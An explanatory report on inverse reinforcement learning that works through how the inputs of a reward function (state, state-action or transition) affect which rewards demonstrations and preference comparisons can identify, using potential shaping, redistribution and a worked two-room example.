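# How the inputs of a reward function determine which rewards data can identify

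## What a reward function depends on, and what it means to identify it

In a sequential decision problem, someone acts, the situation changes, and they act again. A reward function assigns each step a number that expresses how good it was, and the decision maker tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, the reward function defines the task. Economists use the same function and usually call it a utility function.

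For some tasks, the reward function is obvious. In chess, it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning work on the subject, contrasts chess with tasks like cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, where it is unclear what reward function to write down. For such tasks, the reward can be inferred from what people do, or from what they say they prefer when asked.

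Anyone inferring a reward function from data must first decide whether the reward may depend on the current situation alone, on the situation and the action, or on the whole step, including the resulting situation. This choice matters when the reward is unknown, although it hardly matters when the reward is known and the task is to compute good behaviour in a fixed environment.

### The decision problem

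The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states s (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of actions a, and transition probabilities P(s'|s,a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s'. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment. A discount γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

A run through the process (state, action, state, action and so on) is a trajectory. Its return is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

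G = R(s₀,a₀,s₁) + γR(s₁,a₁,s₂) + γ²R(s₂,a₂,s₃) + …

With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V(s) of a policy is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows it. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in s once and follows the policy from then on. The two define each other:

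Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) · [R(s,a,s') + γV(s')], where the sum runs over next states s'

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a), where the sum runs over actions a

An optimal policy makes V as large as possible in every state, and it does so by taking only actions with the highest Q.

### The three reward domains

The domain of a reward function is the set of inputs it may depend on. The narrowest domain in common use is the set of states, which gives a state-only reward, r(s). For example, an agent might be rewarded for each time step it spends in a warm room, regardless of how it got there. In this report, the agent receives r(s) for the state it is in, not the state it enters next.

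A reward that depends only on the current state cannot express how much effort an action takes. Someone on the ground floor can take the stairs or the lift, and the stairs take more effort even though the starting state is the same. A state-action reward, r(s,a), can represent that difference.

Suppose someone carries a tray of glasses from the kitchen to the dining room, and occasionally a glass breaks on the way. The starting state and the action are the same whether or not a glass breaks, so a penalty for the breakage must also depend on the resulting state, which makes it a transition reward, R(s,a,s'). To penalise the act of breaking only once, the reward must depend on both the state before and the state after. A state-only reward could penalise the state "there is a broken glass", but that penalty would recur at every step until someone swept up, and it would apply equally to a person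 who walked in and found the glass already broken.

A reward on a wider domain can express any reward on a narrower one. For example, r(s) is a transition reward that ignores its other two inputs. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, distinguishes the forms by what they can value. A state reward can value only the states that the agent visits, a state-action reward can also value the actions themselves, and a transition reward can value a particular successor state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses rewards on outcomes alone and states the substantive assumption behind them, that the desirability of an outcome does not depend on how it came about. That assumption may not hold for the tray-carrier's employer.

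Papers define reward functions on different domains, which makes their theorems harder to compare. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that Ng and Russell (2000), who first formally posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour, assumed that rewards depend only on the state, and that later work by Cao and colleagues assumed that they depend on the state and action. Skalse and Abate let rewards depend on the whole transition.

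### Why the domain hardly matters for computing behaviour

Take any transition reward and average it over next states:

r̄(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) · R(s,a,s')

The result is a state-action reward. R enters the formula for Q above only through this average, so replacing R with r̄ leaves every policy's Q-values and value function unchanged. If breaking a glass carries a penalty of 10 and one trip in twenty breaks one, the average penalty is 0.5 per trip, and planning with a flat penalty of 0.5 per trip gives the same recommendations as planning with a penalty of 10 per breakage. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) accordingly remark in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that transition rewards add no generality in a fixed decision process.

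Averaging can't reduce r(s,a) to r(s) in the same way, because averaging over actions requires knowing the policy, which is what one is trying to compute. But the reward can be made to depend only on the state by adding states that record the last transition. For example, "in the dining room" splits into "in the dining room, having just broken a glass" and "in the dining room, having just arrived with everything whole". Each new state then gives a reward of R(s,a,s')/γ for the transition it records. This reward arrives one step late, but dividing by γ offsets the extra discounting, so returns are unchanged.

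Because of constructions like these, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the choice of domain "usually a formality" when the purpose is to model a task. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, however, that a transition reward may be easier to specify when the transition probabilities are unknown. In the tray example, one can know what a glass costs without knowing how often people drop them.

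### Reward learning and its two kinds of ambiguity

Reward learning means inferring a reward function from data. One common kind of data is demonstrations, which record the states and actions of someone who already pursues the reward. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used it to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, which improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They believe this is the largest published real-world application of the method.

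The other common kind is comparisons. A person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one. Since people make mistakes, and make more of them when the options are close, researchers often model the choice as a Boltzmann comparison: the log-odds of preferring one trajectory to the other are proportional to the difference between their returns. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1−p)), so even chances give zero.)

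Cao and colleagues use the Lucas critique from economics to argue for learning the reward behind a demonstration instead of only copying the behavior. Decision rules change when the environment changes, so a rule copied from one environment may predict badly in another, while the reward would still apply. Whether it has to be the *right* reward depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate observe that any reward that helps with imitation is enough for someone who only wants to imitate a demonstrator, but not for someone who wants to understand the demonstrator's motives.

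Uncertainty about the reward has two different sources. One is sampling error. A short record of behaviour gives only a rough estimate of how often the demonstrator takes each action, and a longer record improves it. Cao and colleagues note that if every state and action keeps recurring, the observed frequencies converge to the true policy and transition probabilities.

Estimates of a reward do not converge to it when several rewards fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. Such a reward is called partially identifiable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the argument in its simplest form. If two rewards lead to the same policy under the same dynamics, the recorded data have the same probability distribution under both, so no estimator that uses only those data can tell them apart, however long the record. Collecting more of the same data will not remove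 this ambiguity, but this may not matter, since all the rewards that fit may serve the intended use equally well.

### Why the equivalence of domains fails in inference

Averaging over next states turns a transition reward into a state-action reward. Inference has to run in the opposite direction, from behaviour back to the reward, and the average does not determine what went into it. A charge of 10 for each broken glass and a flat charge of 0.5 for each trip have the same average when one trip in twenty ends in a breakage, so a demonstrator with either reward would behave identically in that house. (The change from one to the other is an instance of next-state redistribution, which the next section defines.)

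The average also depends on the dynamics. If the carrier gets a better tray and breaks a glass on only one trip in a hundred, the first reward averages 0.1 per trip, while the second still averages 0.5. The two rewards were interchangeable with the old tray, but now they favour different behaviour. Skalse and Abate caution that the transition reward and its average are equivalent only relative to one particular transition function.

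Batra instead asks what one could learn about unknown dynamics from the optimal actions for every reward in a given domain, and proves that the three domains are not interchangeable. Optimal actions for all state-only rewards constrain the dynamics least, those for all state-action rewards constrain them more, and those for all transition rewards completely determine the transition probabilities in every state where the agent has at least two actions.

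Auxiliary states don't help either, because an analyst can only use states that the record contains. If the log gives the room and the action but does not mention the glasses, the analyst has no state to assign the penalty to. Skalse and colleagues conclude that restricting the domain then means assuming that the true reward really is constant in the next state (and, for r(s), in the action too), which may or may not be warranted. Even if the log is detailed enough to build the auxiliary states, the analyst still has to find one number for every remembered transition, because the "state-only" reward on the enlarged state space is the old transition reward in a different notation.

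### The two-room example

In a small example, an agent moves between two rooms, A and B. The action "stay" always keeps the agent in its current room. The action "go" takes it to the other room with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it where it is. The discount factor is 0.5. The true reward is state-only, with 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A.

An optimal agent always goes from A and always stays in B. It would do the same if B's reward were 100 or 0.01, so its behaviour shows which room is better but not by how much. Partly for this reason, much of the theory assumes instead that the demonstrator follows the soft-optimal policy, also called the maximum causal entropy policy, which maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus in each state is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), times a weight, which is 1 in this example.

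Rawat and Rust doubt that people have a taste for randomness. Economists derive the same choice probabilities from a different model, in which the agent always takes its best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. Kang proves that the two models give the same policy when the shocks have a suitable distribution, so we cannot tell from observed behaviour which model is right. The algebra below applies to both.

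Consider one state first and treat the Q-values there as given. The agent chooses probabilities that maximise Σ π(a|s)Q(s,a) plus the entropy. Setting the derivative to zero gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) plus a constant that is the same for every action, and hence

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,b), where the sum runs over all actions b

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

Every action gets a positive probability. With two actions, the log-odds of "go" are Q(s,go) − Q(s,stay). V now includes the entropy bonuses as well as the rewards.

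The four Q-values in the two rooms are

Q(A,stay) = 0 + 0.5·V(A)

Q(A,go) = 0 + 0.5·[0.8·V(B) + 0.2·V(A)]

Q(B,stay) = 1 + 0.5·V(B)

Q(B,go) = 1 + 0.5·[0.8·V(A) + 0.2·V(B)]

Write D for the value difference V(B) − V(A). Subtracting the first line from the second gives log-odds of "go" in A equal to 0.4D, and subtracting the third from the fourth gives −0.4D in B. It remains to find D. The formula for V, with the "stay" term taken out of the logarithm, becomes

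V(A) = 0.5·V(A) + log(1 + exp(0.4D))

V(B) = 1 + 0.5·V(B) + log(1 + exp(−0.4D))

The first logarithm exceeds the second by 0.4D, because 1 + exp(x) equals exp(x) times 1 + exp(−x). Subtracting the upper line from the lower therefore gives D = 1 + 0.5D − 0.4D, so 0.9D = 1 and D = 1/0.9 = 1.111. The log-odds of "go" are +0.444 in A and −0.444 in B, so the probabilities of "go" are 0.609 and 0.391.

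| Room | Action | Where it leads | Q-value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0.940 | 0.391 |
| A | go | B with 0.8, A with 0.2 | 1.384 | 0.609 |
| B | stay | B | 2.495 | 0.609 |
| B | go | A with 0.8, B with 0.2 | 2.051 | 0.391 |

An observer who watches 100 visits to room A will estimate the 0.609 with a standard error of about 0.05, and 10,000 visits reduce that to 0.005. But if we add 5 to the reward in both rooms, making it 5 in A and 6 in B, both values rise by 10 (5 per step, discounted at 0.5). D is still 1.111 and the agent still goes from A with probability 0.609, so no number of visits will reveal the extra 5. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the general reason: the policy depends on the Q-values only through their differences across actions, so a change to the reward that raises the Q-values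 of both actions in a room by the same amount does not change the policy there.

The reward function's domain determines how much freedom there is for such changes. A state-only reward in this environment has 2 parameters, one per room. A state-action reward has 4. A transition reward has 8, and two of those belong to transitions that never happen, since "stay" never changes the room. The soft-optimal policy provides two numbers for determining these parameters, the probability of "go" in each room. For state-action rewards with n states and k actions, Cao and colleagues count n·k unknowns and n·(k−1) independent observations, which leaves n parameters free, or 2 here. The same subtraction for transition rewards leaves 6.

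For state-only rewards it leaves none, which is too optimistic, because the extra 5 was undetectable. The log-odds in B are the negative of those in A whatever the rewards in the two rooms, so the two probabilities provide only one independent piece of information.

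## How to work out which rewards fit the data

Subtracting the number of observations from the number of unknowns gave the wrong number of free parameters for state-only rewards in the two rooms. Even a correct count would give only the number of dimensions spanned by the rewards that fit the data. Someone who wonders whether a demonstrator minds breaking glasses needs to know which rewards those are.

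Skalse and colleagues give a general procedure for finding the rewards that fit the data. They treat the data source as a function of the reward and group together all rewards that produce the same output. They then describe each group by the changes that turn one member into another.

### Data sources and uses as functions

Let f be the function that maps each reward to the data it would generate. For a soft-optimal demonstrator in a known environment, f(R) is the soft-optimal policy for R. For a person who compares trajectories, f(R) gives the probability, for every pair of trajectories, that the person would prefer one to the other. Using the whole policy or all the probabilities, instead of a sample, assumes unlimited data. If the true reward is R*, a sensible learning algorithm ends up with some R' for which f(R') = f(R*), but the data do not determine which one.

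The invariance partition of f divides all rewards into groups, with R₁ and R₂ in the same group exactly when f(R₁) = f(R₂). If f returns the soft-optimal policy in the two rooms, the reward that gives 0 in A and 1 in B is in the same group as the reward that gives 5 in A and 6 in B. If f returns only the optimal actions, the group also contains the reward that gives 0 in A and 100 in B.

The same construction applies to what people do with a learned reward. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns whatever someone wants to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. Learning R' instead of R* does no harm if g(R') = g(R*). The invariance partition of g therefore describes the ambiguity tolerance of that use, because rewards in the same group are interchangeable for it. A data source f is good enough for the use g if, for all rewards R₁ and R₂,

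f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In that case, Skalse and colleagues call f "no more ambiguous than" g, and every group of f fits inside a single group of g. If f and g are both data sources, f is at least as informative as g. For example, the soft-optimal policy in the two rooms is no more ambiguous than the set of optimal actions, so watching a soft-optimal demonstrator is enough to compute an optimal policy there. The reverse does not hold, because the optimal actions do not determine how often a soft-optimal agent takes them.

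All of this depends on f describing the demonstrator correctly. Skalse and colleagues concede that human demonstrations are rarely optimal and rarely noisy in exactly the way assumed. When f is wrong, the group of rewards that an analyst computes from the data may not contain the true reward.

### Why ambiguity carries over

Suppose g can be computed from the output of f, so that g(R) = h(f(R)) for some function h. Then any two rewards R₁ and R₂ with the same output under f also have the same output under g, because applying h to both sides of f(R₁) = f(R₂) gives g(R₁) = g(R₂).

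In the standard models of a demonstrator, the reward determines a Q-function, the Q-function determines a policy, and the policy determines how likely each recorded trajectory is. If two rewards have the same Q-function, no algorithm can tell them apart from recorded behaviour. Skalse and Abate conclude that if an intermediate object, such as the Q-function, is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is everything computed from it. A single check early in the chain can therefore rule out many data sources.

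### Potential shaping

A group usually has infinitely many members, so we describe it using a set T of transformations, which are rules for turning one reward into another. We choose T so that f(R₁) = f(R₂) exactly when some transformation in T turns R₁ into R₂. The data source then determines the reward "up to T". To prove this, we must show that every transformation in T leaves the data unchanged and that no other transformation does. Without the second part, T might miss some rewards that fit the data.

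The best-known transformation is potential shaping. It uses a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and changes the reward to

R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

This works like a loan. The agent receives γΦ(s') when it moves to s' and pays back Φ(s') one step later, by which time discounting has made the repayment worth exactly what the agent received. (In an environment with terminal states, where the process ends, Φ has to be zero in those states.)

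In the two rooms, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. Shaping then adds 0.5 to the reward for every step that ends in B and subtracts 1 from the reward for every step that starts in B. The subtraction cancels the original reward for being in B, leaving 0.5 for each step that ends in B and nothing for any other step. Choosing Φ = r does the same to any state-only reward, since r(s) + γr(s') − r(s) = γr(s'). So a reward of r(s) for the state the agent is in and a reward of γr(s') for the state it enters differ only by potential shaping.

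Shaping changes the return of a trajectory by an amount that depends only on the first state. To see this, add up the discounted shaping terms along the trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −Φ(s₁) in the second, which carries a factor γ. The Φ(s₂) terms cancel in the same way, and so on along the sum, like the sections of a telescope sliding into one another. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left. Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, and γⁿ shrinks to zero, so for a complete, infinite trajectory

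G' = G − Φ(s₀)

An agent that starts in B and stays there forever collects 2 under the original reward and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 under the shaped one, which is lower by Φ(B). An agent that starts in A, reaches B on its first attempt and stays there collects 1 under both. In a trajectory fragment, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish. For example, the single step from A to B has a return of 0 under the original reward and 0.5 under the shaped one. Data about fragments can therefore reveal shaping that data about complete trajectories would not.

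Averaging the return over all trajectories that begin with state s and action a gives Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for any policy. The Q-values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so the actions keep their ranking. Skalse and colleagues prove that the Q-values of a soft-optimal agent shift in the same way. In room B they fall from 2.495 and 2.051 to 1.495 and 1.051. Their difference is still 0.444, so the agent still leaves B with probability 0.391. Adding 5 to the reward in both rooms, which the data could not detect, was also potential shaping, with Φ = −10 everywhere, because 0.5·(−10) + 10 = 5.

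### What Ng, Harada and Russell proved

Potential shaping comes from work on training agents, where the reward is known. Trainers often add bonuses to guide an agent towards a goal, but want the best behaviour to stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) preserve the optimal policies whatever the environment's transition probabilities. They also traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping procedures to bonuses of other forms.

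Such a bug is easy to create in the two rooms. Suppose a trainer wants the agent to find B and adds 3 for every move from A to B. Without the bonus, an agent in B does best by staying there, for a return of 2. With the bonus, an agent that starts in B and always chooses "go" gets an expected return of 2.86, so it does better by repeatedly leaving B than by staying. Potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 6 also adds 3 for every move from A to B, but it subtracts 6 for every move back to A and 3 for every step that starts and ends in B, which removes the incentive to go back and forth.

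Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless one assumes more about the decision process.

The converse covers only changes that must be safe whatever the original reward was, because a decision process includes its reward. Two particular rewards can rank policies the same way in every environment without differing only by shaping and scaling. Skalse and Abate give an example that carries over to the two rooms. One reward function gives 1 when "go" from A succeeds and 0.5 when it fails. The other gives 0.5 for success and 1 for failure, and both give 0 for everything else. If "go" from A succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5p under the first function and 1 − 0.5p under the second. Both values are positive for every p, so both functions in effect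 reward trying to leave A, and they rank all policies in the same order whatever the dynamics are.

### Changes that depend on the environment

When the dynamics are known, more changes to the reward become undetectable. Cao and colleagues contrast the 1999 result, which covers every environment, with their own, which describes all the state-action rewards that produce a given soft-optimal policy in one fixed environment.

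Next-state redistribution changes how a transition reward is spread over the next states, while keeping its average for every state and action:

Σ P(s'|s,a) · R'(s,a,s') = Σ P(s'|s,a) · R(s,a,s')

In the original two-room reward, "go" from A gives 0 whether it succeeds or fails. A reward that gives 1 if "go" succeeds and −4 if it fails has the same average, since 0.8·1 − 0.2·4 = 0. As with the penalty for broken glasses, the two rewards match only under these dynamics. Redistributing the reward also changes the returns of individual trajectories. Reaching B from A on the first attempt and staying there now has a return of 2 instead of 1, and trajectories in which "go" fails have correspondingly lower returns.

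Positive scaling multiplies the reward by a constant c > 0, giving R' = c·R. If B gives a reward of 3 instead of 1, the optimal actions stay the same, but a soft-optimal agent behaves differently because the rewards have grown while the entropy bonus has not. The log-odds of "go" in A rise from 0.444 to 1.333, and its probability rises from 0.609 to 0.791. An observer who knows the weight of the entropy bonus can therefore work out the scale of the reward from soft-optimal behaviour.

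The reward on a transition that never happens can have any value. For example, "stay" never leads from A to B, so a reward of a million for that transition makes no difference. This is a special case of redistribution, because an impossible transition has probability zero in the average.

Unreachable transitions are a separate case. They are possible, but only from a state the agent never reaches. Suppose every run starts in B and someone jams the door, so that "go" from B always fails. No recording will then show what the agent does in A, and the reward for being in A could be 0 or −50. The full policy would still include the agent's choice in A, which gives some information about the reward there, so this ambiguity arises with recorded trajectories but not with policies. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to environments with continuous states and actions,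 where the data don't determine the reward wherever the demonstrator goes with probability zero.

Combinations of these changes can describe an invariance partition exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other. These are therefore the only differences between rewards that someone ranking policies in that environment can tolerate.

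Someone who only wants an optimal policy can tolerate more ambiguity in the reward. A reward with the same optimal policy can be constructed by picking any value for each state, then choosing average rewards so that the optimal actions attain those values exactly and all other actions fall short by any amount. For instance, if both rooms have a value of zero, the reward can be 0 for going from A and for staying in B, −7 for staying in A, and −0.1 for going from B. This reward has the same optimal policy as the original, but no combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling can turn one into the other. Under the original reward, the two wrong actions fall short by the same amount, and none of those changes could make one fall short by 70 times as much as the other.

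### What a Q-function identifies

The Q-function comes first in the chain from reward to behaviour, so all later steps inherit its ambiguity. Rearranging its definition gives

Σ P(s'|s,a) · R(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s')

Someone who knows the Q-function, the policy and the dynamics can compute the right-hand side of the equations, because V follows from Q. The Q-function therefore determines the average reward for every state and action. The averages also determine the Q-function, because the equations have only one solution for Q. So two rewards have the same Q-function exactly when they have the same averages, that is, when they differ by next-state redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove this for the Q-function of any given policy, for the optimal Q-function and for the soft-optimal one.

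In the two-room example, the soft-optimal values are V(A) = 1.880 and V(B) = 2.991. For "go" from B, the expected value of the next state is 0.8·1.880 + 0.2·2.991 = 2.102, so the average reward is 2.051 − 0.5·2.102 = 1.000.

If the reward depends only on the state and action, the reward for going from B must be 1. If the reward may also depend on the next state, 1 is only the average over next states. The agent might get 1 every time, or 1.25 for getting through the door and 0 for failing, or 0 for getting through and 5 for failing. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same averaging step to reduce the identifiability of transition rewards to that of state-action rewards.

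For state-only rewards, the Q-function gives more information than needed, because the Q-values for "stay" and "go" each yield the same r(B). Skalse and colleagues note that the value function of a known policy is enough. Under the optimal policy, V(B) = 2 and the agent stays in B, so r(B) = 2 − 0.5·2 = 1.

A demonstrator whose policy comes from a Q-function can reveal no more about a transition reward than its averages. One can't compute the returns of complete trajectories from the Q-function. Redistribution changes these returns, as in the example where the lucky trajectory was worth 2 instead of 1, but it doesn't change the Q-function. If every trajectory starts in A, shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1 changes the Q-values in B but not the returns. Each source can therefore distinguish some rewards that the other can't, so they are worth combining.

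### Restricting the rewards to a domain

So far the reward could depend on the whole transition. An analyst who assumes a smaller domain also has to keep only the changes that turn one permitted reward into another.

This rule has to be applied to shaping and redistribution together, because combining them can change a state-action reward in ways that neither can alone. Redistribution alone can't change such a reward, which is already its own average over next states. Shaping alone can only add a constant, because the term γΦ(s') brings in the next state unless Φ is the same everywhere. But redistribution can replace that term with its average over next states, which depends only on the state and action. Considering each change separately would therefore wrongly suggest that soft-optimal demonstrations determine a state-action reward up to an added constant.

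That conclusion is wrong because one change can leave the domain and a second can return to it. The table starts with the original two-room reward, then shows it after shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1, and finally after redistribution replaces each reward value with its average.

| Transition | Original reward | After shaping | After shaping and redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay, A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
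| A, go, B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A, go, A | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B, stay, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, go, A | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B, go, B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

After shaping, the payment for "go" depends on whether it succeeds, so the reward is no longer a state-action reward. Redistribution makes it one again. The last column isn't the original reward plus a constant, yet it produces exactly the same soft-optimal policy. The combined change is expected shaping:

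r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Skalse and Abate use this case to warn that one must combine the transformations before restricting them, and they doubt that any general shortcut exists.

Skalse and colleagues make this mistake in an appendix to the earlier paper. They restrict redistribution and shaping separately and conclude that, in the smaller domains, Boltzmann policies (noisy policies that favour actions with higher optimal Q-values) leave the same ambiguity about the reward as Boltzmann comparisons between trajectories. The table contains a counterexample, because expected shaping leaves such policies unchanged but changes the comparisons. One trajectory moves from A to B at once and stays there, and another stays in A forever. Their returns differ by 1 under the original reward but by 0.4 + 0.5·1 = 0.9 under the reward in the last column, so a person with that reward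 would choose between them with different odds.

For state-only rewards, the rule removes more, because expected shaping has to add the same amount for every action in a state. In room A it adds 0.5·Φ(A) − Φ(A) for "stay" and 0.5·[0.8·Φ(B) + 0.2·Φ(A)] − Φ(A) for "go". These are equal only if Φ(A) = Φ(B), so the rewards that fit can differ only by a constant, like the extra 5. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, in general, soft-optimal behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant potentials pass this test. Whether that holds depends on the transition probabilities.

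### What a smaller domain assumes

Restricting the domain can reduce ambiguity but never increase it, because each group of indistinguishable rewards loses the members outside the domain and gains none. A data source that was good enough for some use therefore remains so, and one that was not may become good enough. Skalse and Abate give the extreme case of a domain that contains a single reward, where no ambiguity is left even though the data have contributed nothing.

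The reduction is therefore only as reliable as the assumption that the true reward lies in the smaller domain. Skalse and Abate add that the learning algorithm must always return a reward from that domain.

Suppose the agent's true reward is the one in the last column of the table, perhaps because it enjoys trying the door in A. An analyst who assumes a state-only reward sees probabilities of 0.609 and 0.391 and infers that being in B gives 1 more reward than being in A. This inferred reward fits the data perfectly, and no further data from these rooms will reveal the error. The two rewards rank all policies in these rooms the same way, so the error does no harm when choosing a policy there, but the analyst is still wrong about what the agent wants.

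In other cases the data can show that the assumed domain is wrong. State-only rewards always give opposite log-odds of "go" in A and B, so an agent that goes with probability 0.6 in both rooms can't have a state-only reward. Cao and colleagues prove that every policy that gives each action a positive probability has a state-action reward that fits it, so such a policy can't rule out state-action rewards.

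## Demonstrations when the reward may depend on actions or next states

A policy that gives each action a positive probability is soft-optimal for infinitely many state-action rewards, and Cao and colleagues give a formula that produces all of them. The observer has to know the policy π, the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the weight λ of the entropy bonus, which is 1 in the two-room example. Now choose any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their Theorem 1 states that

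f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · v(s')

is the only state-action reward for which π is the soft-optimal policy and v is the value function.

### Deriving the formula

With an entropy weight of λ, the soft-optimal policy satisfies

λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

For a state-action reward f, the Q-value is f(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · V(s'). Substituting this and solving for f gives the formula, with V in place of v. So every reward that leads to π has this form, where v is that reward's value function.

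It remains to show that any v will do. If we pick v at random and compute f from it, the true value function of f might turn out to be something else. Call the true one V, and let g(s) = [V(s) − v(s)]/λ be the discrepancy. Putting the formula for f into V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) and simplifying gives

exp g(s) = Σ π(a|s) · exp(γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · g(s'))

where the outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. Consider the state where g is largest, and call that largest value M. Each inner sum is an average of values of g, so it is at most M, and the right-hand side is at most exp(γM). Hence M ≤ γM. Since γ is less than 1, M can't be positive. The same argument at the state where g is smallest shows that the smallest value can't be negative. So g is zero everywhere and V = v. (Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality here, but comparing averages is enough.) The Q-values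 are then λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the soft-optimal policy for those Q-values is π.

The theorem shows that the n free numbers left by the count in the first section are the values v(s), one for each of the environment's n states. Each choice of v gives a different reward, because a reward has only one soft-optimal value function, so the set of rewards that fit has exactly n dimensions. An observer who doesn't know λ has one more free number.

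Economists had this result earlier. Kang credits it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who used a model in which the agent's choices vary because of random shocks instead of an entropy bonus. They proved that if two rewards produce the same choice probabilities under the same dynamics and discount factor, they differ only by expected shaping, as defined in the previous section. The terms v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) · v(s') in the formula are expected shaping with the potential Φ equal to −v. Since the two models produce the same policies, the 2002 and 2021 theorems describe the same set of rewards.

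### Two free numbers in the two rooms

In the example, the logarithms of the soft-optimal agent's action probabilities are −0.940 for "stay" and −0.495 for "go" in A, and the other way round in B. The formula becomes

f(A,stay) = −0.940 + 0.5·v(A)

f(A,go) = −0.495 + 0.9·v(A) − 0.4·v(B)

f(B,stay) = −0.495 + 0.5·v(B)

f(B,go) = −0.940 + 0.9·v(B) − 0.4·v(A)

Each row of the table below is a reward that leads to exactly the same behaviour.

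| v(A) | v(B) | A, stay | A, go | B, stay | B, go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.940 | −0.495 | −0.495 | −0.940 |
| 1.880 | 2.991 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.880 | 1.991 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 4.060 | 8.505 | −0.495 | −4.940 |

The second row is the true reward, and the third is the shaped reward from the previous section. In the fourth row, both actions have high rewards in A and negative rewards in B, yet the agent tries to leave A more often than it stays. This is because the reward in A is 4.445 higher for "go" than for "stay", while the chance of landing in B lowers future value by only 0.4·10 = 4. In B the agent mostly stays, because the reward is 4.445 lower for "go" than for "stay", and the chance of reaching A raises future value by only 4.

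An agent with the reward in the fourth row would much rather start in A than in B, while an agent with the true reward would rather start in B. Someone who sees only the policy can't tell these two agents apart, and so can't infer which room the demonstrator likes better. This is a larger ambiguity than the undetectable extra 5 in both rooms, which didn't affect how the rooms compared.

The policy does constrain the reward in other ways. Eliminating v(A) and v(B) from the four equations leaves two that every fitting reward satisfies:

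f(A,go) = 0.8 + 1.8·f(A,stay) − 0.8·f(B,stay)

f(B,go) = −0.8 + 1.8·f(B,stay) − 0.8·f(A,stay)

We can choose any two rewards for staying, and the policy then determines the two rewards for going. Economists often make such a choice by convention. If the reward for staying is 0 in both rooms, the reward for going must be 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B.

### The logarithm of the policy as a reward

The first row of the table is the simplest reward in the family. With v = 0, the formula reduces to f = λ log π, so one can compute this reward from the policy alone, without the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Its rewards are all negative, but every state has a value of zero because, in either room, the agent's entropy bonus of +0.669 per step cancels its expected reward of −0.669.

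This reward is a strange candidate for what the agent wants. Under it, neither room is better than the other, and the agent just likes heading for B when it is in A and staying put when it is in B. Under the true reward, the agent likes being in B and uses the door to get there. So the observer can't distinguish a preference for an outcome from a preference for the actions that lead to it. Cao and colleagues similarly explain that, in general, the Q-function adds the immediate reward to the value of what comes later, and that behaviour in one environment is not enough to separate the two.

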